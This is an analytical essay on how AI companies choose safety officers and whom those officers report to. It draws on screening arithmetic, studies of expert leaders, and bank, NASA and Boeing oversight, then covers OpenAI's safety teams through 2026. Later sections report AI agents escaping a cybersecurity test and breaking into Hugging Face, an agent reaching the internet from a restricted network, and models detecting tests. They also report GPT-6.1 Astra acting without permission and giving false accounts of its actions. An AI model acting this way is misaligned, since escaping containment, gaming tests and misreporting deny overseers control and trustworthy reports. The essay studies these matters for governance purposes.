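Suppose each release that a careful officer clears has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, while each release that a careless one clears has a 5% chance. After ten releases, the careful officer has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 60% chance. If one candidate in ten is careful, ten clean releases raise the chance that a candidate is careful from 10% to only 14%. Raising it to 50% would take more than 50 clean releases. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according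 to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. At that pace, 50 releases would take about 15 years, and the last models would have little in common with the first.

Experts also disagree about what a competent officer would do. Robinson argued in an essay for The Atlantic that the industry has not even defined alignment, the aim of training AI to respect human values, and that models are getting better at detecting when someone is testing them (The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*). An expert who trusts the current tests and one who thinks models can tell they are being tested may each consider the other incompetent. Their forecasts don't help a leader decide who is right. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI safety institute, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will drive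 humanity extinct at around 50%, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* pointed out that nobody can test such a prediction. A lay leader who chooses one respected expert over another may take a side in this dispute without realising it.

### A screening example

An expert interviewer can greatly improve the odds of choosing a competent safety officer. Suppose 100 people apply for the post and 10 of them are competent. A lay interviewer who does slightly better than chance passes 60% of the competent candidates and 40% of the rest. That lets through 6 competent candidates and 36 others, so a candidate who passes has a 14% chance (6/42) of being competent. An expert who passes 90% of the competent candidates and 10% of the rest lets through 9 of each, which raises the chance to 50%. If a second, equally accurate expert independently interviews those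 18, about 8 competent candidates and 1 other remain, and the chance rises to 90%.

The general rule is

odds after = odds before × (pass rate of the competent / pass rate of the rest).

The ratio is 1.5 for the lay interviewer and 9 for the expert. Adding lay interviewers is a poor substitute for finding an expert. If six lay interviewers judged independently and the company hired only someone all six approved, the probability could rise to 56%. But a competent candidate would have less than a 5% chance of winning all six approvals, so the company would often have nobody to hire.

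| Selection | Competent candidates left | Others left | Chance that a remaining candidate is competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| One lay interview | 6 | 36 | 14% |
| One expert interview | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Two independent expert interviews | 8.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Two expert interviews with a shared error | 8.1 | 6.1 | 57% |
| One lay interview, then only agreeable candidates | 1.8 | 21.6 | 8% |
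| Two independent expert interviews, then only agreeable candidates | 2.4 | 0.5 | 82% |

In the fifth row, the experts make the same mistake, perhaps because both are too impressed by a long list of publications. Each still passes only 9 of the 90 incompetent candidates, but 6 of the 9 are the same people. The second interview therefore removes only 3 of the incompetent candidates who passed the first, and the chance of a competent hire is 57%. Two experts may well make the same mistake if they trained in the same laboratory or share a view on whether tests of models can be trusted, and a lay leader who sees them agree will be more confident than is justified.

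In the last two rows the appointer also wants someone agreeable. Competent candidates probably raise more objections in an interview, so suppose that 30% of them seem agreeable, compared with 60% of the rest. This preference halves the odds that the hire is competent. After a lay interview the chance of a competent hire falls to 8%, which is worse than choosing a candidate at random. Two expert interviews reduce the harm, but they don't make an agreeable officer willing to disagree with the boss.

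The example also helps quantify Wentworth's point about hiring someone to choose. Suppose the chief executive uses a lay interview to pick an expert interviewer from a pool with the same mix of competent people and pretenders. The interviewer then has a 14% chance of being competent. If a pretender judges candidates no better than a layperson does, the final hire has a 19% chance of being competent, not much better than the 14% chance if the chief executive had chosen alone.

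### Better ways to choose

If it is easier to identify a field's leading experts than to rank ordinary candidates, a company can avoid much of this problem by having an outside panel of those experts assess the candidates. This is probably the most valuable remedy for a lay chief executive. The panel should include people who disagree about AI risk, since they are less likely to make the same mistake. Each member should record a verdict before hearing the others, to prevent the herding described in the previous section. The panel will also be less inclined than the chief executive to favour someone agreeable, unless its members hope for work from the company.

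*Why and how to assess expertise*, an essay by a recruiter in the effective altruism movement, disputes the assumption that only experts can recognise experts. It says that any expert must process information in ways that novices don't, work regularly with relevant information, have some way of finding out when they are wrong, and have spent enough time doing all this. In fields with little feedback, such as long-range forecasting, an interviewer can look for substitutes, such as comparing views with other forecasters and studying each failed prediction. These four conditions can rule out some non-experts but can't confirm that anyone is an expert. If every competent candidate in the example met them, along with 40% of the rest, the chance of a competent hire would be 22%. The author kept a second method private because candidates could game it more easily, but candidates for a well-paid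 job could game any published checklist.

Work samples are more promising because a layperson can mark them if an expert has prepared the answers. The company could give candidates an old evaluation with the elicitation steps removed and see who notices. Anthropic found this kind of lapse in its own tests in 2024. If competent candidates find such a fault 80% of the time and others 20%, a candidate with a 10% chance of being competent has a 64% chance after finding two unrelated faults. This mainly tests whether someone can spot known mistakes. According to the LessWrong page on the security mindset, building a strong argument that a system is secure takes a different mindset from finding holes in one. An officer has to judge such arguments, so candidates should also assess a complete case for releasing a model.

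A company can score a candidate's past predictions only if they have come true or failed. It can therefore score forecasts of which tasks the next model will be able to do or how soon outsiders will get past a safeguard, but not forecasts of catastrophe. It must also count false alarms, because someone who warns of every danger will eventually be right about one.

An earlier proof showed that, in the general case, any contract for forecasts that guarantees an informed expert a profit also lets an uninformed one guarantee a profit. In *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011) showed that the buyer can screen out the uninformed if the expert's possible findings are restricted in the right way. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of some failure is either 1% or 20%, and a pretender, not knowing which, puts it at 10%. The company offers a choice of two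 bets. The first pays $1 if there is no failure and costs $20 if there is one. The second costs $1 if there is no failure and pays $6 if there is one. An expert who knows the true chance can pick a bet that makes money on average, while the pretender expects to lose on both and should decline. If the true chance could also be 10%, the contract would have to reward an expert who truthfully reported that, and the pretender could give the same answer.

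Practitioners know things about their colleagues that no interview will uncover, such as whose objections have turned out to be right. A commenter on *Why and how to assess expertise* suggested asking insiders who know the candidate only casually, presumably because friends are biased. But practitioners may prefer an officer who won't delay their work, so it may help to ask them in confidence whose criticism would make them recheck a result, rather than whom they would like in the post.

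Board approval does less to improve accuracy. A lay board that interviews the chief executive's choice adds a second lay opinion. Even if the board judges independently, the chance of a competent hire rises only from 14% to 20%. A board is more useful if it stops the chief executive from selecting for agreeableness, which requires seeing the whole shortlist, including the candidates the chief executive found difficult.

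### Do experts make better leaders?

A company could also avoid the problem by choosing a chief executive, or at least a senior executive, who can judge the work. Amanda Goodall, a management researcher, has spent much of her career studying whether organisations do better under leaders who have excelled at the organisation's main activity.

*Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) compared hospitals whose chief executives had trained as doctors with hospitals whose chief executives had not. It covered the top 100 American hospitals in each of three specialties, taken from a magazine's 2009 ranking. Hospitals led by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on the ranking's 100-point quality index, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In cancer care, they averaged 31.6 and the others 23.6. But whether the chief executive was a doctor accounted for only 9% of the variation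 in scores among the cancer hospitals.

Goodall warned that this was only a correlation, since excellent hospitals may prefer to hire doctors, or doctors may prefer to lead excellent hospitals. Her work on basketball deals with this objection better. *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2011) analysed 219 seasons of coaching in the NBA between 1996 and 2003. Teams coached by a former all-star player typically finished about six places higher, in a league of 29, than teams whose coach had never played in the NBA. The result held after adjusting for lasting differences between teams, and teams that hired a former top player also improved more within a year. The paper also found an effect when it used a statistical method designed to correct for good teams attracting good coaches.

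Goodall and Pogrebna (2014), in *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment*, extended the research to Formula One from 1950 to 2011 and found that the most successful team leaders were disproportionately former drivers. In a later summary, *How to stay in pole position*, Goodall reported that ten years of competitive driving was associated with a 16% higher chance of the leader's team doing well in a race. Teams led by former drivers or mechanics did better than those led by managers or qualified engineers, which suggests that practical experience mattered more than a degree. Goodall and Pogrebna also summarised a nine-year study of 55 research universities, in which how often a president's research had been cited explained 16% of the differences in the universities' later performance.

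Other researchers have found more mixed results. Kaiser, Schmid and Schlüchtermann (2020) compared 370 German hospitals, taking account of their size, ownership and competition. Those led by doctors had fewer deaths from pneumonia and more satisfied patients. Those led by people with business or economics degrees had better results in hip and knee surgery and, less certainly, better finances. Pilny and Roesel (2020) studied German state health ministers and found that those trained as doctors increased hospital capacity and funding. Under these ministers, hospitals hired more doctors and doctors' job satisfaction tended to rise, but output barely changed and productivity growth slowed. An expert may therefore understand a profession well and still favour its members.

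The basketball results are fairly good evidence that expertise can help a leader, but in basketball everyone sees the score. A safety officer's successes are mostly invisible, so neither the officer nor the employer can learn from them as easily. These studies also concern the people who run an organisation. In Goodall's theory of expert leadership, such leaders help by basing strategy on knowledge of the work, setting a standard for others, creating good conditions for the core staff and taking a long view. A chief executive who has trained models may do all of this and still know little about preventing accidents.

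### Machine learning or safety engineering?

People in the field disagree about whether a safety officer should come from machine learning or from an industry that has long managed the risk of disaster, such as aviation or nuclear power.

The argument for requiring machine learning expertise is that an officer needs it to see what a test has left out. A former airline safety manager would probably have missed the gaps in elicitation that Anthropic found in 2024. Practitioners may also ignore an outsider. In the MIRI dialogue, Amber warns Coral that Topaz will dismiss advice from someone who has never built a drone. Stan reported that OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president in July 2026, which suggests that it regards the two as closely tied.

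Robinson argues that AI companies should bring in people from other industries that already manage high-risk systems, and should run their laboratories with layers of safeguards so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Someone who is good at building a technology may not be good at foreseeing how it will fail, as Yudkowsky's Topaz illustrates. The German health ministers also suggest that an officer who has spent a career among AI researchers may give too much weight to what researchers want.

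Outsiders' methods will transfer only in part. Procedures for authorising dangerous work or reporting a near miss don't depend much on the technology. Estimates of how likely a system is to fail depend on it more, and some AI models can apparently distinguish a test from real use, which an engine part cannot do. A licence from another industry is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fuchs and Garicano noted that certification partly solves the problem of pretenders by setting a minimum standard, but an aviation licence sets that standard only for aviation. Robinson accepts that borrowing from other industries is not enough, and also calls for new science to make models behave safely when nobody is watching.

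The ideal officer would have experience in both machine learning and a regulated industry such as aviation or nuclear power, but few people do. If one candidate in ten had each background and the two were unrelated, only one in a hundred would have both. A lay leader would also have to recognise two kinds of expertise instead of one. The right compromise depends on which of the officer's jobs matters most. Safety research requires a background in machine learning, while someone from a regulated industry may be better at policing compliance. For judging releases, the safer choice is probably an officer from machine learning with a deputy from a regulated industry, because an officer who can't read the test results has to rely on practitioners to interpret them and is no better placed to judge a release than the chief executive who appointed them.

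## Does it matter to whom a safety officer reports?

A safety officer can report test results to the chief executive or to the board of directors. The chief executive usually wants the launch, while the board is less invested in it but also less familiar with the work. AI developers are too few and too young for anyone to have compared the two arrangements statistically, so the evidence comes from banking, spaceflight and aviation.

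### Banks in the financial crisis

A bank's chief risk officer monitors how much the bank could lose from lending and trading. The job resembles a safety officer's because the bank earns more in good years by taking risks that the officer may want to refuse.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether a risk officer's reporting line affected a bank's share returns during the crisis. They compared how 372 American banks were governed in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They had details of reporting lines for only 85 banks, most of them large, whose shares lost 26% on average. After adjusting for size, capital and other features, they found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than the rest. Banks whose risk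 officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower than the rest. Giving the officer a seat among the top executives made no detectable difference.

These effects are enormous, but they rest on 13 banks, seven with a risk officer who reported to the board and six with one who reported to the chief executive. The other 72 had a different arrangement or no such officer. One or two unusual banks in either group could account for much of the gap. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no valid statistical tool for ruling out hidden causes. A board that wants to hear directly from its risk officer probably also prefers cautious lending, and its bank might have come through the crisis better regardless of the reporting line.

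The results for board risk committees suggest that formal structure does little by itself. Having a committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting it held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. By those figures, a committee had to meet more than six times a year to be associated with higher returns than having no committee, and the typical one met four times.

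A larger dataset supports the broader claim that banks with strong risk management suffer smaller extreme losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) followed 72 large American bank holding companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank every year from 1994 to 2009 on an index with six components. Four concerned the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with financial experience and whether it met more often than average. The index doesn't cover whom the risk officer reported to, so the study is evidence about the officer's standing and the board's attention to risk.

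The outcome was tail risk, meaning a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average was 4.7%. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the gap between a middling bank and one in the top sixth, was associated with tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the method. That would reduce the average loss on a bad day from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. This modest improvement is much more believable than a gap of 52 points between two small groups of banks.

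Ellul and Yerramilli tested cause and effect more carefully. The larger of their two estimates comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in culture. They also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls after Russia's 1998 financial crisis, and higher predicted scores were still linked to lower tail risk. They still thought part of the link probably arose because some banks had become more cautious, and so both cut their risks and strengthened their controls. When they split the index into its parts, smaller losses in 2007 and 2008 were associated mainly with better oversight by the board's committee, and less with the officer's relative pay.

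Requiring US banks to strengthen their risk oversight did not clearly make them safer. Rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and a risk committee of the board. Banks with at least $10 billion needed only the committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied. Risk fell in both groups after 2010, and it fell no further at the banks that had to add a committee. At banks that had to add a risk officer, share-price volatility ended up higher than the comparison implied, by 23% of the typical level. But only four banks had to add one, and the effect disappeared when the study left out the crisis years.

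CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises an analysis that extended the data to 2018. Of 120 versions of the analysis, 3% showed a significant fall in risk, 14% a significant rise, and the rest no clear change. The researchers could not observe whether the new officers reported to the board as the rules required. A bank that appoints an officer only because the law requires it may also give that officer little power.

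*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new and complex derivatives that regulators hoped to restrain. The officers tended to come to the job aiming for the best return for a given level of risk, and the derivatives suited that aim. The appointment may also have made other managers less vigilant, since watching for risk was now somebody else's job. An AI developer could have the same problem if practitioners test less carefully because a safety officer will check the results later.

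### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, in the years before it failed. He checked that the bank followed its regulators' rules, particularly when selling to customers. Moore told a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. James Crosby, the chief executive, removed him in a reorganisation at the end of 2004 and gave the bank's senior risk post to an executive from the sales side. Moore brought a whistleblower claim, which HBOS settled. KPMG, the bank's auditor, had investigated his allegations at the bank's request and rejected them. Crosby also denied them, but resigned as deputy chairman of the financial regulator after Moore's evidence became public.

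Moore said he had access to the board, so he already had a way to warn it. But he had no protection from the chief executive, who could abolish his job.

A better reporting line might not have saved the bank. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which reported on the failure in 2013, traced the largest losses to corporate lending, where HBOS wrote off about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011. Most of that was outside Moore's job. But the Commission did conclude that the risk department was weak by design. The bank's divisions held the real power over risk, and successive heads of risk had too little experience of the work and knew that their best chances of promotion were elsewhere in the bank.

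### When an independent risk manager works

Economic theory takes account of those chances of promotion. *Financial Risk Management*, by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, models a trader who proposes an investment and a risk manager who can refuse it. The trader chooses between a risky asset and a safer one that are equally good on average. A public signal, correct with probability q, then indicates which will pay off this time. The trader earns a larger bonus if the risky asset succeeds and bears no loss if it fails. Approval uses up capital, so the manager approves only when their own expected reward exceeds that cost.

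Suppose the signal favours the safer asset. The trader will respect it only if

q × F(q × h₂) × g₂ > (1 − q) × F((1 − q) × h₁) × g₁.

Here g₁ and g₂ are the trader's rewards when the risky and the safer asset succeed, h₁ and h₂ are the manager's, and F gives the chance that the manager approves. Each side is the product of the chance that the asset succeeds, the chance of approval and the reward. The manager rarely has to refuse anything, because a trader who expects a refusal proposes the safer asset.

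The next table applies the formula to the simple case where the cost of capital is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. It shows how many times larger the trader's bonus for a risky success can be before the trader starts to ignore the evidence.

| Chance that the evidence is right (q) | No risk manager | Manager with the trader's incentives | Manager paid the same for either success |
|---|---|---|---|
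| 52% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 16 |

In this model, a risk manager whose bonus rises with risk as steeply as the trader's adds nothing. Independence therefore depends on pay as much as on reporting lines, which is another reason not to give safety officers launch bonuses. Even a fully independent manager can fail. A trader with a steep enough bonus will gamble on getting approval, and if the evidence is little better than chance, the manager has hardly any more reason to refuse a bad proposal than a good one.

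Landier and colleagues also considered charging more capital for investments that go against the evidence. A large enough charge always works in the model, but someone has to price the risk correctly. UBS, a Swiss bank with huge losses on American mortgages, had passed its cheap funding on to its traders without adjusting for risk.

The last threat they studied was a side payment, such as a trader offering the prospect of a lucrative job on the trading floor. A trader who stands to gain more from the risky asset can afford to offer more. At HBOS, the ordinary career ladder gave the heads of risk much the same incentive without a bribe. A safety officer who hopes to run a product team one day is in a similar position, even while reporting to the board.

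### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the left wing. Engineers asked three times during the flight for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, blamed the loss of the shuttle on NASA's organisation as well as on the foam that struck the wing. It described a safety organisation that depended on the shuttle programme for funding and could not carry out detailed analyses of its own. Safety staff therefore had to choose between approving the programme's engineering and arguing against people who nearly always had more data. During Columbia's last flight, they attended the meetings about the foam strike but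 did not challenge the conclusions.

The Board recommended a technical authority that would control safety requirements and all waivers of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA created one under its chief engineer, and in 2006 moved most of the authority to engineering departments at its field centres, outside the programmes' chain of command.

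The new arrangement was soon tested. At a review in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam on the tank might still come loose. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overrode them, reasoning that the crew of a damaged shuttle could take refuge on the space station. The two men did not take their objection further. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, but the outcome of a single flight, like that of a single AI model release, is little evidence of whether the decision was right. The two officials' independence ensured that Griffin heard their objection and had to answer it openly, but he still made the decision.

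The reporting line explains why safety staff were weak, but it doesn't fully explain why almost nobody in charge saw the danger to Columbia. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier flights for which NASA had pictures, and every one of those shuttles had returned safely. Managers had come to regard the damage as a maintenance problem. The engineers who assessed the strike on Columbia had to use a model whose test data came from debris hundreds of times smaller. A fully independent safety officer using the same model might also have missed the danger.

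### Boeing's employees acting for the regulator

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate some of its inspection work to employees of the manufacturer. Under an earlier system, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers, who dealt directly with FAA staff. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed them. By the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

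In September 2020, a US House committee published its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX. It had obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's MCAS flight-control software activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. These employees had a duty to the FAA but reported to managers at Boeing, who had more influence over their careers.

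But the reporting line cannot explain everything that went wrong. Boeing's engineers made MCAS more powerful late in the design without reconsidering its reliance on one sensor, and their safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Better-protected employees might have questioned both choices, or might have shared the assumptions. Working outside Boeing also did not prevent the FAA's own specialists from being overruled. The committee described how their managers sided with Boeing over the protection of the aircraft's rudder cables, in a dispute unrelated to the crashes.

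In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and forbids their employer to interfere with their work. Boeing still employs them, partly because they know the aircraft far better than an outsider could.

### What people stop telling an independent monitor

The case for leaving inspectors inside the company is that they get more information there. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) sets out the theory, using a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. Better information improves the board's advice but also makes the board more likely to interfere, so a chief executive facing a tough, independent board tells it less. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board that is told more.

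The same reasoning applies to a safety officer. Suppose a chief executive learns of a worrying test result before the officer does. Using invented figures, say the officer's advice on it would be worth 10 to the executive and a delay would be a loss of 100. An officer friendly to the executive would cause a delay 5% of the time, an expected loss of 5, so the executive gains by sharing the result. An independent officer would cause a delay 30% of the time, an expected loss of 30, so sharing would leave the executive 20 worse off, and the executive keeps quiet. If the officer has no other source, choosing the independent one has reduced the chance of a delay from 5% to zero.

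Giving the officer an independent source of information helps, but may not be enough. If the officer has an even chance of finding the result anyway, the executive loses an average of 10 by staying silent, compared with 20 by sharing it. If discovered concealment also carries a penalty of 25, the average loss from silence rises to 22.5, and the executive does better to share the result. An independent officer therefore needs a right to see test results and a board that punishes anyone who withholds them.

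Adams and Ferreira suggested another solution, which is to have one board advise and another monitor, as in countries where companies have separate management and supervisory boards. In practice, bank risk officers have leaned towards one role or the other. According to *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, some wanted to influence big decisions as experts, while others tried to build risk measures into how the bank judged performance. An AI developer could likewise have one person help researchers make a model safer and another judge whether the model may proceed. The first would need the researchers' trust, which bears on whether safety staff should sit inside research teams. The second could more easily report to the board.

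### What carries over to AI developers

The most transferable lesson is that a safety officer's career should not depend on people the officer might obstruct. At both HBOS and Boeing, people whose duty was to raise problems were in that position. OpenAI's head of safety systems, who in July 2026 reported to a vice president responsible for both research and safety, is in a comparable one. A sensible compromise would be to keep the officer in the chief executive's daily meetings, where the information is, but let only the board dismiss the officer or set their pay. The Dodd-Frank rules required a similar double reporting line, but their disappointing results are a reason not to expect much from the line alone. The Columbia investigation suggests that the officer also needs their own staff and computing power, so that they can run tests without asking the research team for either.

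Reporting to the board helps less if the board wants what the chief executive wants. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and on some measures did worse, perhaps because those directors had pushed for profit beforehand. In the earlier example, a board loyal to shareholders would stop a release at a 1% chance of serious harm, while the public would want it stopped at 0.1%. Directors whom shareholders do not choose, such as those elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, might be closer to the public's view. The board also has to be able to enforce its decisions against the chief executive, which OpenAI's board could not do in November 2023.

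The biggest difference between banks and AI developers is that banks have settled measures of risk. A director who doubts a bank's risk officer can look at unpaid loans, capital reserves and the share price on bad days, and researchers can use the same figures to compare dozens of banks. These measures failed badly before 2007, but they gave everyone shared figures to debate. AI developers can measure some of what a model can do, and an independent officer is probably most useful there, because the evidence is good enough to hold practitioners to account. But developers have no accepted way to measure the chance that a release will lead to a catastrophe. On that question, they are closer to the first row of the table above, where even a manager with the right incentives makes little difference. If the safety officer and the chief executive give the board different estimates, the directors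 have no figures of their own to settle the disagreement.

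## What has happened to safety teams at AI companies?

Since 2023, AI developers have opened, merged and closed safety teams and lost many of the people who led them. They have also, less often, held models back on safety grounds. Most public information about these events comes from company statements, press reports and former employees. Nobody with full access to the documents has published an investigation like the one that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Any of these events could reflect people's incentives, a lack of expertise, a weak reporting line, or just routine reorganisation at a fast-growing company.

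### OpenAI's early teams

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, according to a CNBC story cited in Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*. Safety researchers need the same chips that the company uses to train new models and serve customers, so this was a large promise.

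OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what the two had leaked (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May. Leike said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI closed the team the same week and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Fortune later reported that the team never received the 20% of computing power it had been promised.

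The promise reportedly covered four years with no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could give the team little in its first year without clearly breaking its word. Incentives explain this case best, because the executives had other valuable uses for the chips and the team had no way to claim its share. A lack of expertise explains very little, since Sutskever and Leike were among the best-known researchers in the field. But Sutskever had also taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and that conflict might have ended their leadership of the team even if the team had received all the chips it was promised.

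More people left over the summer. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight, including John Schulman, another co-founder, who went to Anthropic. Fortune reported in October that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months up to August, a loss that routine turnover does not easily explain. The article also said that Mira Murati, a senior executive who left that autumn, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Safety staff who win such arguments only because a particular executive listens to them can lose that influence when the executive leaves.

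OpenAI later closed two smaller groups. It closed the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. It closed the Mission Alignment team in early 2026, according to *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, by the Italian news agency Adnkronos. Neither team seems to have had a formal role in approving releases. Ordinary management explains these closures as well as anything else, but OpenAI was probably not giving the teams' work a high priority if it kept closing them.

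### The reorganisation of July 2026

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024, left the company. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

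This change altered the reporting line, but it is unclear whether it weakened anyone's judgement. Heidecke's departure doesn't prove that it did, because executives often leave when a reorganisation puts someone new above them.

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The report attracted a lot of attention because earlier that month, OpenAI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied the report the next day. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) had repeated it without asking the company for comment, and the outlet that published it later acknowledged that it should have asked. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

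Both accounts describe separate leads for each subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job, but the accounts differ on whether the people doing this work still form a team. CTech quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Critics replied that no single team now had the whole picture. A danger that crosses subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills to interfere with its own training, could then be missed unless Saachi Jain, to whom all the leads report, looks for it.

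Ordinary management could also plausibly explain what happened at OpenAI. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was losing executives outside safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) listed the chief revenue officer, who had lasted less than a year, and a former chief operating officer among those who had recently left. The head of ethics and the chief futurist had also left. Safety staff may have been leaving an unstable company at about the same rate as everyone else, but the published data isn't sufficient to compare the rates.

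### Pauses and a cancelled launch

In the same months, OpenAI repeatedly slowed its work for safety reasons. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw it fail in ways the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended their access and used the failures to design new tests. Larger interruptions followed in August and September. Several affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.

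| What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity | Two weeks, ending by 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended | Until 28 August |
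| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its instructions and misreported its actions | Beyond the planned October launch |

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the stricter security it introduced in August had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring needed extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by whatever it monitored. Unlike the resources promised to Superalignment, these went to safeguards already in use.

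Anthropic had said days earlier that it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. If Freedman is right, the earlier resignations gave the remaining staff some bargaining power, because executives could see that the threat to leave was real.

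OpenAI released Astra in September, after reporting much better results than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. An outside tester therefore found a weakness even though OpenAI had improved what it measured, which is more consistent with limited expertise than with a lack of will.

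In the September incident, an agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under a procedure OpenAI had published in August, staff should pause an activity within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert unless they can show that the alert is false. If this alert was in that category, they were about two hours late. Nobody has suggested that an executive wanted the run to continue, so the most likely explanation is an ordinary management problem, an untested emergency procedure. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has since introduced a system called Control Room to monitor such jobs and stop them quickly.

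GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a safety judgement overriding a commercial plan. OpenAI had intended to launch it in October. Testers found that it was better than earlier models at finishing hard tasks, but it sometimes carried on without permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done. On 28 September, Jain announced that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, 2026). Some outlets called this a delay and others a cancellation, but the difference is small because OpenAI planned to keep training the underlying model.

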